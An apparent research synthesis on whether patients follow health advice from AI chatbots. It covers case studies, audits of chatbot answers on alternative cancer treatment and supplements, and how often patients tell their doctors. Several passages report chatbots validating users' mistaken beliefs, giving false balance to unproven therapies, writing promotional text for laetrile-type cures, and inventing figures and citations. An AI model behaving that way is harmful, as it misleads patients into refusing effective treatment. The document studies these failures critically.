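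Two-thirds is well short of the 90% of participants in the Dutch skin cancer trial who said they would act on an alarming result from AI alone. People therefore seem considerably more likely to say they will act than to do so, though the people and the problems were different. A chatbot giving the same advice as a nurse would probably get somewhat lower compliance, because callers have made the effort to ask a person what to do, and the nurse can ask questions and urge them to follow the advice.

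Symptom checkers are websites and apps that ask a fixed series of questions and then recommend a level of care. They are more like chatbots than a nurse is, but researchers have mostly asked people who use them what they planned to do.

### Why people don't do what they intend

People often fail to do what they intend, which psychologists call the intention-behavior gap. In 2006, Webb and Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior by 0.36, a little over half as much. The three-minute chatbot conversations about the HPV vaccine showed a larger gap, raising parents' intentions to vaccinate but not reported vaccinations.

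Cost widens the gap between accepting advice and acting on it, particularly for chatbot users. West Health reports that 27% of recent users in the Gallup survey had turned to AI partly because they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit. When a chatbot tells these people to see a doctor, it is recommending the visit they were trying to avoid. Effort matters in the same way, as 21% said they didn't have time to make an appointment.

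People most readily follow advice that takes little effort and is easy to undo. WYSU's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026), an NPR report, describes a cancer patient, Burt Rosen, who told an AI that he had migraines and nausea after sleeping. It asked what position he slept in and suggested using two pillows instead of one. He tried it, and the headaches stopped. If it hadn't worked, he could have gone back to one pillow the next night.

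Stopping a statin can look just as reversible to a patient, since she can restart it whenever she likes. But she could have a heart attack in the meantime, and restarting the statin wouldn't reverse the damage.

A patient who is afraid of a symptom may go to hospital sooner, while one who is afraid of hospitals may delay even after agreeing that she should go. Fear of the advice itself offers some protection, but only when patients can recognize the danger. Raynes and Maese report that 11% of recent users said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe, and people presumably seldom follow such advice.

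### Whether advice to do less is easier to follow

Advice to do less should lead to action more often than advice to do more, because a patient who stops taking her tablets, for example, doesn't have to book, buy or explain anything. The Australian helpline figures support this, though the difference partly reflects how the researchers measured compliance.

In the eHealth survey, AI advice led users to seek care almost as often as to forgo it. Fierce Pharma's *AI medical advice changes care decisions of most users* reports that more than 70% of AI users had changed a decision about seeking care because of what the tool told them. This includes 36% who decided against it, so at least 34% presumably decided to seek it. EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* emphasizes that respondents were more likely to forgo care than to pursue it, but the difference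 can have been only one or two percentage points.

The Dutch trial suggests the opposite, since participants were much more willing to see a doctor after an alarming result than to stay home after a reassuring one. When people fear cancer, seeing a doctor seems worth the trouble to be certain.

These results are consistent with each other if the ease of doing less influences patients mainly when nothing seems urgent. A patient who stops her statin feels no worse the next day, so she is more like a helpline caller with a minor complaint than a person looking at a suspicious mole.

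Her chatbot also advises her to do two things, stop the statin and take the capsule. She could do only the easier one, stopping the statin that night but never getting around to ordering the capsules.

### Joe Riley

Riley, the leukemia patient who refused treatment after using an AI tool, was a 75-year-old retired neuroscientist in Seattle. The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that his oncologist, Eddie Marzbani, told him in August 2024 that it was time to start treatment. Riley liked Marzbani but wanted time to think. At a later visit, Riley was sure he had Richter's transformation, a rare complication in which a slow-moving leukemia turns aggressive, and that the treatment would make it worse. Marzbani saw no sign of the complication in his symptoms, blood tests or scans.

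Riley had been using Perplexity, an AI search engine that cites its sources. In the summer of 2025 his son Ben, who writes a newsletter about the limits of AI, found out and warned him that Perplexity's report could be full of invented claims. Riley texted back one of the papers it cited as proof that the evidence was "crystal clear". Ben then consulted two experts. One of them, David Bond, found percentages in the report that seemed to be made up and couldn't recognize his own study in its summary.

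Riley still refused the treatment. Months later, as his health got worse, he agreed to it, but by then he was frail and stopped after a few infusions. He died in December 2025.

Much of the father's reluctance predated his use of a chatbot. An illness that doctors never explained had ended his career in his thirties and left him skeptical of medicine. He was also afraid of spending time in hospitals, according to Ben's essay, which the AI Incident Database reprinted as *The role of AI in the death of my father* (2026). Ben doesn't think AI killed his father, and considers it possible, "perhaps even likely", that without it his father would have found some other research to justify refusing.

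But Riley had radiation for lung cancer soon after his diagnosis and, after some false starts, treatment for kidney disease, so a general dislike of medicine doesn't explain why he turned down this one treatment for about a year. Perplexity gave him a specific reason, with citations he could read and partly check, and it let him argue with an oncologist on what felt like equal terms. Neither account reproduces his conversations with the chatbot, so it is unclear whether he or Perplexity first raised Richter's.

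His case shows that an educated patient who knew AI could be wrong, and heard the same from people close to him, could still follow its answer when his life depended on the decision. It can't show how often this happens. It also can't show how long he would have lived with earlier treatment, since he had two other serious diseases.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

In the second case, the chatbot seems to have supplied a method rather than a reason. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water the staff offered him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and when he tried to leave, the doctors held him for psychiatric care.

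After recovering, one patient explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride). He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Bromide was once a common sedative, but it builds up in the body and can cause paranoia and hallucinations. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter, against a normal upper limit of about 7, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

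He had decided on his own that chloride was dangerous and that he would give it up. Without a chatbot, he might have continued with a bland diet or bought a supermarket salt substitute. ChatGPT apparently added the name of a chemical that he would have been unlikely to think of himself.

The chatbot may not have advised the man to eat bromide. The doctors never saw his conversation, and they suspected that the substitution he had read about was meant for another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The man may therefore have partly constructed the advice he acted on, by applying a true statement about chemistry to his diet.

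The blood test makes this case unusually strong evidence that the man acted, since the doctors didn't have to rely on his word that he had taken bromide. But it shows very little about how often people do this. Doctors publish reports of poisonings like this because they are unusual, and someone who asked the same question and then lost interest would never appear in a medical journal.

### A chatbot that sent a patient to hospital

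Bethany Crystal, who runs a consulting business in New York, woke from a nap with red spots all over her legs and described them to ChatGPT. The chatbot told her, "You need immediate evaluation for possible bleeding risk," according to WYSU. She went to an emergency department, and after three frightening days she learned that she had immune thrombocytopenic purpura, a disorder in which the immune system can leave the blood with too few platelets to clot properly.

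Crystal says she might not have gone in time if ChatGPT had been less insistent. She could easily have waited to see whether the spots faded. NPR doesn't mention any prior belief of hers that the chatbot could have contradicted or confirmed. If she had none, that may have made the advice easier for her to take than the same warning would have been for Riley.

Her story has the same weakness as the other two, because nobody can know what she would have done without the chatbot. In cases like hers, selective reporting favors the chatbot, since people whose lives it may have saved tell others about it, while people it sent to an emergency department for a harmless rash mostly don't.

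### A range for each type of action

The surveys and helpline studies allow rough estimates of follow-through, the share of people who act on the advice they are given. The estimates for seeking care and staying home come from the helpline studies, but the one for seeking care is set slightly lower because people trust AI less than clinicians. The estimate for everyday changes, such as diet, exercise or a new supplement, comes from two surveys. In Rock Health's, 32% of AI users had tried a new health behavior, and in Yun and Bickmore's, 48% had followed some advice.

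Rock Health found that 18% of all AI users had adjusted their medication and that 55% had asked a chatbot about drugs or side effects. If everyone who adjusted their medication had also asked, about a third of those who asked made a change (18 divided by 55). Among people whom a chatbot advised to make a change, the share who did so would be lower if many were acting on a doctor's orders, and higher if most of those who asked never received such advice.

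| What the chatbot advises | Plausible follow-through | Quality of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go to an emergency department or see a doctor soon | 50–70% | Observed, but with nurses and operators |
| Stay home or put off a visit | 60–80% | Observed, but hard to tell apart from doing nothing |
| Change diet or exercise, or add a supplement | 30–50% | Self-reported |
| Stop or change a prescribed drug | 15–40% | Self-reported and indirect |

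Patients who already leaned toward the advice probably fall near the top of each range, and those who had planned something else near the bottom. All four ranges include people who would have done the same thing without a chatbot. This group is probably largest among those who stayed home, because most people stay home for most complaints.

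## Complementary medicine as the test case

Complementary medicine is useful for testing whether people follow belief-matching advice more readily. Many people use it, and many have firm views about it before they ask anyone. A patient who gets an encouraging answer can order the product immediately, without a prescription. The evidence also varies widely between remedies, so the answer a believer hopes for is sometimes correct. That lets researchers separate the effect of agreement from the effect of accuracy, which would be impossible if believers were always wrong.

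### How many people use it

In Europe, 25.9% of people had used complementary medicine in the previous 12 months, according to 2014 survey data cited in *Prevalence, specific and non-specific determinants of complementary medicine use in Switzerland*. The figure ranged from 10% in Hungary to almost 40% in Germany. Fjær, Landet and colleagues (2020), in *The use of complementary and alternative medicine (CAM) in Europe*, analyzed answers from 33,371 people in the same survey and found that use was higher in countries that spend more on health. A lack of doctors is therefore unlikely to be the main reason Europeans use complementary medicine.

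Estimates of complementary medicine use in the United States depend on what the survey counts, and *Trends in the use of complementary and alternative medicine* describes the same problem in Denmark. Nahin, Rhee and Stussman (2024), in *Use of Complementary Health Approaches Overall and for Pain Management by US Adults*, put use at 36.7% in 2022, up from 19.2% in 2002. They counted seven practices, including yoga, massage and acupuncture, but no pills. *Trend and Pattern of Herb and Supplement Use in the United States* reports that 17.9% of adults, or 40.6 million people, used herbs and similar supplements in 2012, a category that includes the statin patient's capsule. A federal survey from 2017 and 2018 that also counted vitamins found a far higher share, 58% within a single month.

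Complementary medicine use is higher among people with cancer. *Lifestyle-Based Approaches to Cancer Prevention and Treatment* estimates that 33% to 47% of patients worldwide use complementary, alternative or integrative therapies. According to *At least i am doing something*, 68% to 73% of cancer survivors take vitamins or minerals, compared with about half of all adults.

Far fewer people use these treatments instead of conventional ones. *Self-Administered Mind-Body Practices for Reducing Health Disparities* cites older US survey data showing that 5.4%, or 12.3 million people, had replaced conventional drugs with complementary approaches to save money, including 11.9% of the uninsured. Many chatbot users also turn to AI because they can't afford a doctor, so the people most likely to replace a treatment may be among the most likely to ask a chatbot about it.

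### Which beliefs predict use

Astin's *Why Patients Use Alternative Medicine* (1998), the classic study of American users, surveyed 1,035 people, 40% of whom had used some form of alternative medicine in the past year. People who saw health as involving body, mind and spirit had 1.4 times the odds of using it. Those with a cluster of values that included environmentalism, feminism and an interest in spirituality had twice the odds. From a starting rate of 40%, these odds ratios correspond to usage rates of about 48% and 57%, so the beliefs matter but are far from decisive.

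In Astin's survey, dissatisfaction with conventional medicine didn't predict use of alternative treatments, but distrust of doctors and a wish for control did matter among the 4.4% who relied mainly on them. A study that grouped people who take a herb with people who reject chemotherapy would therefore mix different motives. Landrum and colleagues also had mixed results, as medical skeptics thought more highly of an invented AI nurse but not of ChatGPT.

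The wish for personal control also appears in milder forms. Bishop, Yardley and Lewith reviewed 94 studies in 2007 and found that users tend to want a part in treatment decisions and to believe they can influence their health. *At least i am doing something* attributes supplement use during cancer treatment to patients' desire to participate in their care. A chatbot suits such patients because it lets them do some research and then gives them something to do.

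People also prefer natural products even when they have no other reason to. In *A Behavioral Confirmation and Reduction of the Natural Versus Synthetic Drug Bias* (2019), Meier, Dillard and colleagues offered volunteers a natural or a synthetic painkiller as a thank-you gift, and about nine in ten took the natural one. In later experiments with imagined illnesses, a short argument that either kind of drug can be good or bad reduced the preference.

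Studies have mostly linked intuitive thinking to belief in complementary medicine, so the evidence that it predicts use is weaker. In a Finnish survey (Lindeman, 2011), people who relied on intuition and believed in the paranormal also tended to believe in complementary medicine. Some of this association may reflect overlap between the questionnaires, since a belief in healing energy could count as both a paranormal belief and a belief in complementary medicine.

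### How believers handle evidence

In one of the clearer tests of selective reading about health, Meppelink and colleagues (2019, *"I Was Right about Vaccination"*) showed 480 parents of young children ten headlines about vaccination and asked which interested them most. Parents chose more headlines that agreed with their views and found a text on their own side more credible, useful and convincing. Parents who were better at understanding health information were more selective. The experiment concerned vaccination, which is close to complementary medicine but not part of it, and didn't test whether parents changed their behavior.

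People who favor a remedy can also misjudge it because they use it a lot. In *The Dark Side of Cognitive Illusions*, Yarritu, Matute and Luque (2015) had volunteers play doctors treating an invented disease with a useless drug. Most patients recovered whether or not they took it. Volunteers who saw many patients take the drug saw many recover afterward, and believed more strongly that it worked. The researchers then added a second drug that did work. Volunteers with the stronger false belief gave the second drug less credit, apparently because they thought the first was already working.

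Cancer patients who combine treatments face the same difficulty, because one person's recovery can't show how much each treatment contributed. Yet one patient interviewed in Benin for *Diagnosis, care pathways, and Complementary and Alternative Medicine (CAM) use*, who regarded conventional medicine as secondary, credited complementary medicine with "70%" of the healing.

Corrections reduce demand for ineffective remedies, but only partly. In *Reducing Demand for Ineffective Health Remedies*, MacFarlane, Hurlstone and Ecker (2018) had 245 people bid for multivitamins in auctions with real consequences. The control group read a basic statement that the product didn't work. Another group saw how many people had reported a benefit from the vitamins and from a placebo, with an explanation of why the pills add nothing, and bid 23% less than the control group. The fuller explanation therefore reduced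 demand more than the basic statement did, much as a sentence about viruses changed preferences in the Bangalore experiment, but most of the demand remained.

### The five-chatbot audit

Chatbots have done well on neutral questions for years. *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions* reports that in 2023, reviewers rated ChatGPT's answers accurate for 96.9% of the questions from a National Cancer Institute page on common myths. People who already hold a belief may ask about it less neutrally. According to HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice*, researcher Nicholas Tiller gave NBC News the example of people who think raw milk is good for them and whose search terms already reflect that view.

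Tiller led an audit, published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, that used questions of this kind. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the team put 50 questions to each of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in February 2025. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and the team wrote them to push the chatbots toward misinformation. Two experts in each field rated the answers. They called an answer problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

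CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic and 19.6% were highly problematic. Carsten Eickhoff, a data scientist, writes in ScienceAlert that 32% of answers to open-ended questions were highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed questions. The closed questions often had one right answer, while the open-ended ones mostly asked for a list, as when a patient asks for the best supplements and the chatbot has to name some.

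The audit's questions on alternative cancer treatment assumed that such treatment works. One was "which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy to treat cancer", according to Futurism's *AI Chatbots Telling Cancer Patients to Try Useless Woo-Woo Treatments*. The chatbots warned that the alternatives were unproven, then gave acupuncture, herbal medicine and special diets the same consideration as chemotherapy. The researchers called this false balance. Urminsky described similar answers about caffeine, in which the warning was shorter than the material the user had asked for. Meta AI declined to answer one question on alternative cancer treatments, one of only two refusals in the audit.

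Even so, about three-quarters of the cancer answers were unproblematic. Only the vaccine answers did better. The nutrition answers did worst, and they matter more for the statin patient because most supplement questions fall under nutrition. Cancer quackery is notorious, and many reputable pages refute it. Less has been written about whether a given supplement lowers cholesterol, and much of that comes from supplement sellers.

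The widely repeated 58% figure for Grok is almost certainly the share of its answers that were problematic to any degree, as ScienceAlert reports, not the share that were highly problematic, as BMJ Group reports. Only 49 answers in the whole audit were highly problematic. If 29 of them had come from Grok, the researchers would be very unlikely to have found no significant difference in answer quality between the chatbots.

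The references were also poor. When the researchers asked for ten scientific references, the median completeness score was 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts. Joe Riley relied on this kind of support when he told his son the evidence was clear.

The one-in-five figure comes from testing free chatbots from early 2025 with questions designed to make them fail. It is a reasonable guide to how a believer's wording could lead those chatbots to give bad answers, but a poor estimate of how often ordinary patients now get dangerous advice.

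### What changes when the user believes in the remedy

The audit had no neutral version of its questions. Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) included one in their study, *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*. Between March and September 2025, they tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 15 alternative therapies and 15 standard cancer treatments. The alternatives included colloidal silver, laetrile and ivermectin.

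Each scripted user asked five questions, and the researchers changed only a few words between versions. A believer said a friend's cancer had improved after the therapy, and a doubter said it had worsened. The believer then asked whether the therapy was safe, said they planned to go ahead "as you recommended", and asked for promotional content for a blog.

When users promoted an alternative therapy, 15.4% of conversations were unsafe, compared with 1.6% when they questioned it. For standard treatments, the rates were 8.7% when users supported the treatment and 13.4% when they questioned it, a difference that could be due to chance.

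The tenfold gap for alternative therapies probably overstates what a real believer would encounter. Of the 125 conversations rated unsafe, 105 contained promotional content, and few patients ask a chatbot to write an advertisement. Complying with the request was also much more dangerous in the believer's version, because a text claiming that laetrile cures cancer is harmful, while one calling it useless is true. Active endorsement of harmful content, which is closer to what a patient might receive, occurred in 43 of all 1,272 conversations (3.4%).

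The unsafe rate also depended on how the researchers sent the questions. When users had mistaken views about either kind of treatment, it was 21.2% if each question was sent separately and 8.1% if all five were in one conversation. The lower figure is more realistic, because some of the separate messages thanked the chatbot for advice it had never given. Rates also varied between models, from 0.8% for three of them to more than a third for Gemma 3 4B and a small DeepSeek model. Another reason for caution is that a language model, GPT-5-mini, did the scoring, and the human-checked sample used to validate its scores contained only two conversations in the lowest category.

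Supplements for less serious conditions are a separate problem, because chatbots can underrate them. In *Validity and reliability of ChatGPT's responses on dietary supplements in Japan*, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each answered 180 questions about whether supplements work. They were right only 55.6% and 58.9% of the time, but they called a supplement effective in just 10.0% and 11.1% of their answers, so at least seven in ten of their errors were not false claims that a product worked. For cancer, each model called a supplement effective only once. The questions expressed no opinion about supplements, though, and Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Using AI Chatbots To Get Reliable Information About Cancer* warns patients that a chatbot becomes more likely to suggest herbs and supplements if they say they want them.

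### False claims in clinical language

A believer may also paste in text from a supplement maker's leaflet and ask the chatbot about it. In a relevant study led from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, researchers gave language models text containing a false medical claim and asked whether anything in it was wrong. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) says they tested 20 models, though Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* mentions only nine.

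The models accepted 32% of the false claims overall, according to Science-Based Medicine. They accepted 46% of those in hospital discharge notes and 9% of those written like Reddit posts. GPT-4o did best among the models that gave usable answers, accepting 10.6%, and Gemma-3-4B accepted up to 64%, though both models are now old.

Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* wrongly describes the 46% and 9% as results for the same claim in two styles. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* explains that physicians inserted invented recommendations into the discharge notes, while the informal set consisted of 140 real rumors from public forums. A model's training data probably includes many rebuttals of a popular rumor but none of a false instruction that a doctor made up for the experiment. Clinical language may well make models more likely to accept false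 claims, but we can't tell by how much from the gap between 46% and 9%.

Rewording individual claims had smaller effects. Saying a senior clinician endorsed the claim raised acceptance from 32% to 35%, while saying it was popular lowered acceptance to about one in eight. A patient who writes that everyone in her support group takes the capsule might therefore make a chatbot less likely to accept her claims about it, at least if she also asks it to look for mistakes, which patients seldom do.

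### Newer models

Later tests suggest that chatbots have improved on ordinary topics. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. The reviewers judged no answer potentially harmful.

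Results on diet are less reassuring. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, an August 2026 comparison, all five chatbots tested on vegetarian and vegan nutrition produced some potentially harmful content. A good adviser would also ask what else the patient takes before suggesting a supplement. In *Evaluating sports nutrition advice provided by general-purpose large language models*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only one of five models reported to ask a clarifying question first, and it did so in only two to four of every ten runs.

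Hou, Gubili and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model*, describe a more specialized model from Memorial Sloan Kettering, for clinicians rather than patients, that looks up source material before answering questions about herbs and supplements. None of these tests repeated the loaded questions about alternative cancer treatment, so it is unclear how much better current chatbots would do on them.

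### Belief, advice and later use

No single study appears to have measured patients' prior belief in complementary medicine, the chatbot's advice and their later use of the treatment. Kouzy and colleagues varied the belief and recorded the advice, but they used scripted patients rather than real ones. Rock Health recorded what chatbot users did but didn't ask what they had believed beforehand. MacFarlane and colleagues measured volunteers' attitudes to supplements and their real bids for them, but the volunteers didn't consult a chatbot.

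The estimate that agreement with prior beliefs adds 8 to 22 acceptances per 100 patients is therefore an extrapolation when applied to complementary medicine. It could be too low for committed believers, though it could also overstate how many of them would act on a recommendation, since many already take the product.

### How people come to harm

The worst outcomes come from refusing effective treatment. Johnson, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Use of Alternative Medicine for Cancer and Its Impact on Survival*, compared 281 Americans who chose alternative medicine alone with 560 similar patients who had conventional treatment. All had breast, prostate, lung or colorectal cancer that hadn't spread to distant organs. After five years, 54.7% of the alternative medicine group were alive, compared with 78.3% of the conventional treatment group. The alternative medicine group's death rate was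 2.5 times as high overall and 5.7 times as high for breast cancer. There was no significant difference for prostate cancer, which often grows slowly.

These patients chose their own treatments, so the groups may have differed in unrecorded ways. The known differences mostly favored the alternative medicine group, who tended to be wealthier and to have fewer other illnesses. The researchers also matched patients on cancer type, stage and age. Some of the alternative group probably had conventional treatment later, which would make the measured gap too small. Confounding is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference, particularly as trials have shown that the refused treatments save lives.

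A second study by the same team, *Complementary Medicine, Refusal of Conventional Cancer Therapy, and Survival Among Patients With Curable Cancers* (2018), looked at 258 patients who used complementary medicine along with at least some conventional treatment. Their death rate was twice that of matched patients who did not use complementary medicine. But 34% of them had refused chemotherapy, compared with 3% of the others, and 53% had refused radiotherapy, compared with 2%. Once the researchers accounted for these refusals, the difference in death rates was no longer significant. The extra deaths seem to have come from refusing conventional treatment, with little sign that the remedies themselves killed anyone.

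Those 258 patients came from a registry of about 1.9 million. Surveys suggest that at least a third of cancer patients use such therapies, so the registry recorded only a tiny and probably unusual fraction of users. The doubled death rate therefore can't be assumed to apply to a patient who drinks ginger tea during chemotherapy.

Cohort studies can also make complementary medicine look more effective than it is. In *High-Dose Intravenous Vitamin C and Mistletoe Therapy in Breast Cancer*, the adjusted death rate was 44% lower among palliative patients who received vitamin C infusions and 54% lower among those who received mistletoe. Patients well enough to attend extra infusions, and able to pay for them, may have lived longer anyway. Both estimates are imprecise, and the one for vitamin C barely reached statistical significance. A randomized trial would have to show benefits this large before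 a chatbot could fairly present them as effects of the treatment.

Direct poisoning is much rarer in proportion to use. *Emergency Department Visits for Adverse Events Related to Dietary Supplements* (Geller, Shehab and colleagues, 2015) estimated about 23,000 such visits a year in the United States, leading to some 2,150 hospital admissions. With well over 100 million Americans taking supplements, that is around two visits per 10,000 users a year. About a fifth of the visits involved unsupervised children who had swallowed the products. The total will miss slow damage that nobody connects with a supplement.

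The liver is the organ most at risk of such damage. In a US network of hospitals studying drug-related liver injury, supplements caused 7% of cases when the network began in 2004 and 20% by 2013 (Navarro, Barnhart and colleagues, 2014). By one estimate, 15.6 million US adults had in the past month taken at least one of six botanicals linked to liver injury, including turmeric and green tea extract (Likhitsup, Chen and Fontana, 2024), though most of them will have come to no harm.

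Interactions with prescribed drugs are harder to count. Qato, Wilder and colleagues (2016) found that 15% of Americans aged 62 to 85 took a combination that could cause a major interaction, but that figure includes pairs of ordinary medicines, and potential interactions often have no effect. The mechanism is well established for some herbs. St John's wort, a remedy for low mood, makes the body break down many drugs faster. In a 2002 Dutch experiment with five cancer patients, it cut blood levels of the active form of the chemotherapy drug irinotecan by 42%. *At least i am doing something* adds that high doses of vitamins C and E may interfere with chemotherapy and radiotherapy.

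| How harm arises | Best available number | Severity for those affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing treatment for a curable cancer | 24 fewer survivors per 100 patients after five years | Often fatal |
| Direct toxicity | About 2 emergency visits per 10,000 supplement users a year | Roughly one visit in ten leads to admission |
| Interaction with a prescribed drug | 15% of older adults exposed to a potential major interaction of any kind | From none to the failure of a vital drug |

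Some complementary treatments help. *When Nature Meets Oncology* reports that several clinical trials support ginger, at 0.5 to 1 gram a day, for nausea from chemotherapy, and that American ginseng reduced fatigue in a large trial. Massage and meditation take time and perhaps money but carry little other risk if the patient continues her cancer treatment. A chatbot that recommended ginger to a patient who already believes in it would be giving good advice as well as agreeing with her. A chatbot that rejected every such remedy would often be wrong, though it would be safer in a few cases.

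In a 2022 trial of 190 adults, Laffin and colleagues found that a low dose of the statin rosuvastatin cut LDL, the harmful form of cholesterol, by 38% in four weeks, while none of six supplements did significantly better than a placebo. Pooled trials suggest that lowering LDL by 1 millimole per liter prevents about a fifth of heart attacks and strokes. If the statin patient's ten-year risk of these were 15% without treatment, replacing her tablets with supplements would leave it about three percentage points higher than staying on them.

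If she takes the capsule alongside her statin instead, the danger depends on its ingredients. St John's wort could weaken some statins. Red yeast rice, a common ingredient in cholesterol supplements, can contain a compound chemically identical to the statin lovastatin, so she could be taking more of the kind of drug she blames for her muscle pain.

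## Whether patients tell their clinicians

When patients tell a clinician about a change they have made to their treatment, the clinician has a chance to catch bad advice. The statin patient will probably see her doctor again before her rising cholesterol does much damage. If she says she has stopped her tablets and is taking a herbal capsule, the doctor can try to change her mind.

A patient who stops her statin and starts taking a capsule because of a chatbot could tell her doctor about the capsule, the statin, or the chatbot. Mentioning the chatbot matters least for her own safety, because the doctor can explain the risks without knowing where she got the idea. It matters more for other patients, because if a chatbot were recommending the same capsule to thousands of people, their doctors would be unlikely to notice unless some patients named the chatbot.

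### Telling a doctor about a remedy

*Disclosure of complementary medicine use to medical providers* (Foley, Steel and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 86 studies from 20 countries. The researchers pooled 14 of these and estimated that 33% of people who used herbs, vitamins or other supplements had told a medical provider about them within the past year. With its margin of error, the estimate ranges from 24% to 43%. Rates in individual studies ranged more widely, from 12% in part of Ghana to 59% in a US national survey.

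For American patients, 33% is probably too low. In the US national surveys that Foley and colleagues list, the share of herb and supplement users who had told a provider rose from 33% in 2002 to 46% in 2007. The 59% from 2012 isn't directly comparable, because that analysis covered all kinds of complementary medicine and only people who had a primary care doctor. Cancer patients may be more likely to tell their clinicians. *Complementary medicine use in US adults with a history of colorectal cancer* reports that about 70% of those using complementary medicine in the 2012 survey had told their physicians. But it also cites a Danish survey in which over half of colorectal cancer patients had not told their physicians, and fewer than 10% said a physician had asked.

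Fear of disapproval was the most widely reported reason for not telling clinicians, appearing in 20 of the 25 studies that covered reasons, but it wasn't the most common reason in any of them. In six, the top reason was that the doctor hadn't asked, and in five it was that the patient didn't think the remedy worth mentioning. *Exploring the Landscape of Complementary and Alternative Medicine (CAM)*, a recent study of multiple sclerosis patients in Riyadh, found the same pattern. Of 64 patients who explained their silence, 33 thought the treatment unimportant, 21 said the doctor hadn't asked, and only eight feared criticism. Most of these patients weren't hiding anything, so they might have told their doctor if asked.

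A patient who stops taking a prescribed statin has more to hide than one who takes vitamin D, because she would have to admit that she went against her doctor's advice. In two US online surveys that Levy and colleagues published in 2018, 46% of respondents in one and 31% in the other had at some point kept quiet about disagreeing with a clinician's recommendation. Many of those who withheld information didn't want to be lectured. The statin patient is therefore probably less likely to tell her clinician than disclosure rates for supplements suggest.

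### Telling a doctor about the chatbot

The evidence on chatbots is thin, and most of it comes from companies or from volunteers recruited online. The most useful figure comes from *How AI chatbots are rapidly reshaping patients’ health behaviors*, a survey by the healthcare technology company Phreesia. It polled 3,322 US patients in April 2026 after they had checked in for a medical appointment, so unlike most of the other surveys, it covered only people who had a clinician to tell. About a fifth used chatbots for health information, and 48% of those users did not discuss it with their doctor.

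Two decades ago, patients were about as unlikely to tell their doctors about web searches, so chatbots may not have made them more secretive. Diaz and colleagues reported in 2002 that 59% of US primary care patients who looked up medical information online had not discussed it with their doctor. In a national survey published by Murray and colleagues in 2003, 16% of adults had found health information online that was relevant to them, and 8% had taken some to a physician.

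Other recent surveys found less disclosure, but it is unclear how many respondents had a chance to tell anyone. *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) surveyed Polish adults, mostly through Instagram. Of 519 who had used AI before a medical visit, 82.5% said they had not told a physician. The researchers did not confirm that the visits took place, and 114 of the 428 who said no had at some time given up a visit because of an AI answer. In a Saudi survey, *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 66% of 383 people had not told a clinician. The figure was 78% among 115 respondents to *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*.

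Young people who ask chatbots about their mental health seem especially private about it. McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed a national sample aged 12 to 21 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026). Of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63% had told nobody and only 16% had told a trusted adult, a category that included parents and teachers as well as physicians.

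Some patients hide their chatbot use from doctors, while others just don't bring it up. In a survey for Zocdoc, an appointment-booking company, 23% of patients had hidden their AI use from a doctor and another 24% said they would (Pennic, 2026, *Zocdoc Report*). Only 26% of patients in the survey had asked AI a health question, so the 23% more likely refers to these users than to all patients. Otherwise, almost nine in ten users would have hidden it. If the 23% does refer to users, about half of the patients in Phreesia's survey who didn't mention their chatbot use might have been hiding it.

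Fear seems to be a bigger obstacle to telling physicians about chatbots than about herbs. When Wójcik and colleagues let respondents choose several reasons for not telling a physician, 88% chose fear of a negative reaction, 73% chose reluctance to undermine the physician's authority, and only 30% said the physician hadn't asked. The sample was unusual, but the difference makes sense because asking a chatbot about a doctor's advice can look like doubting the doctor.

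However, one survey, Wolters Kluwer's *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors*, reports that 42% of patients frequently bring AI-generated information to appointments, rising to 81% of those aged 18 to 24. Zocdoc's *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors* reports that 77% of Gen Z patients had hidden their AI use or would do so. Young patients could mention some uses and hide others, but such a large difference suggests that at least one of the samples was unusual. Wolters Kluwer also sells information products to clinicians.

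Some patients pass on a chatbot's advice without naming the chatbot. Adam Rodman, a Boston internist, told Zocdoc that he more often sees "people trying to attribute [AI use] to something else". In the Polish survey, half of the 880 people who had used AI for health had afterward questioned a doctor's diagnosis or recommendations. Only 12% of those who used it before a visit said they had told a physician about it. The statin patient might say she had "read somewhere" that plants can lower cholesterol, which would give her doctor the same chance to correct her.

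### How clinicians respond

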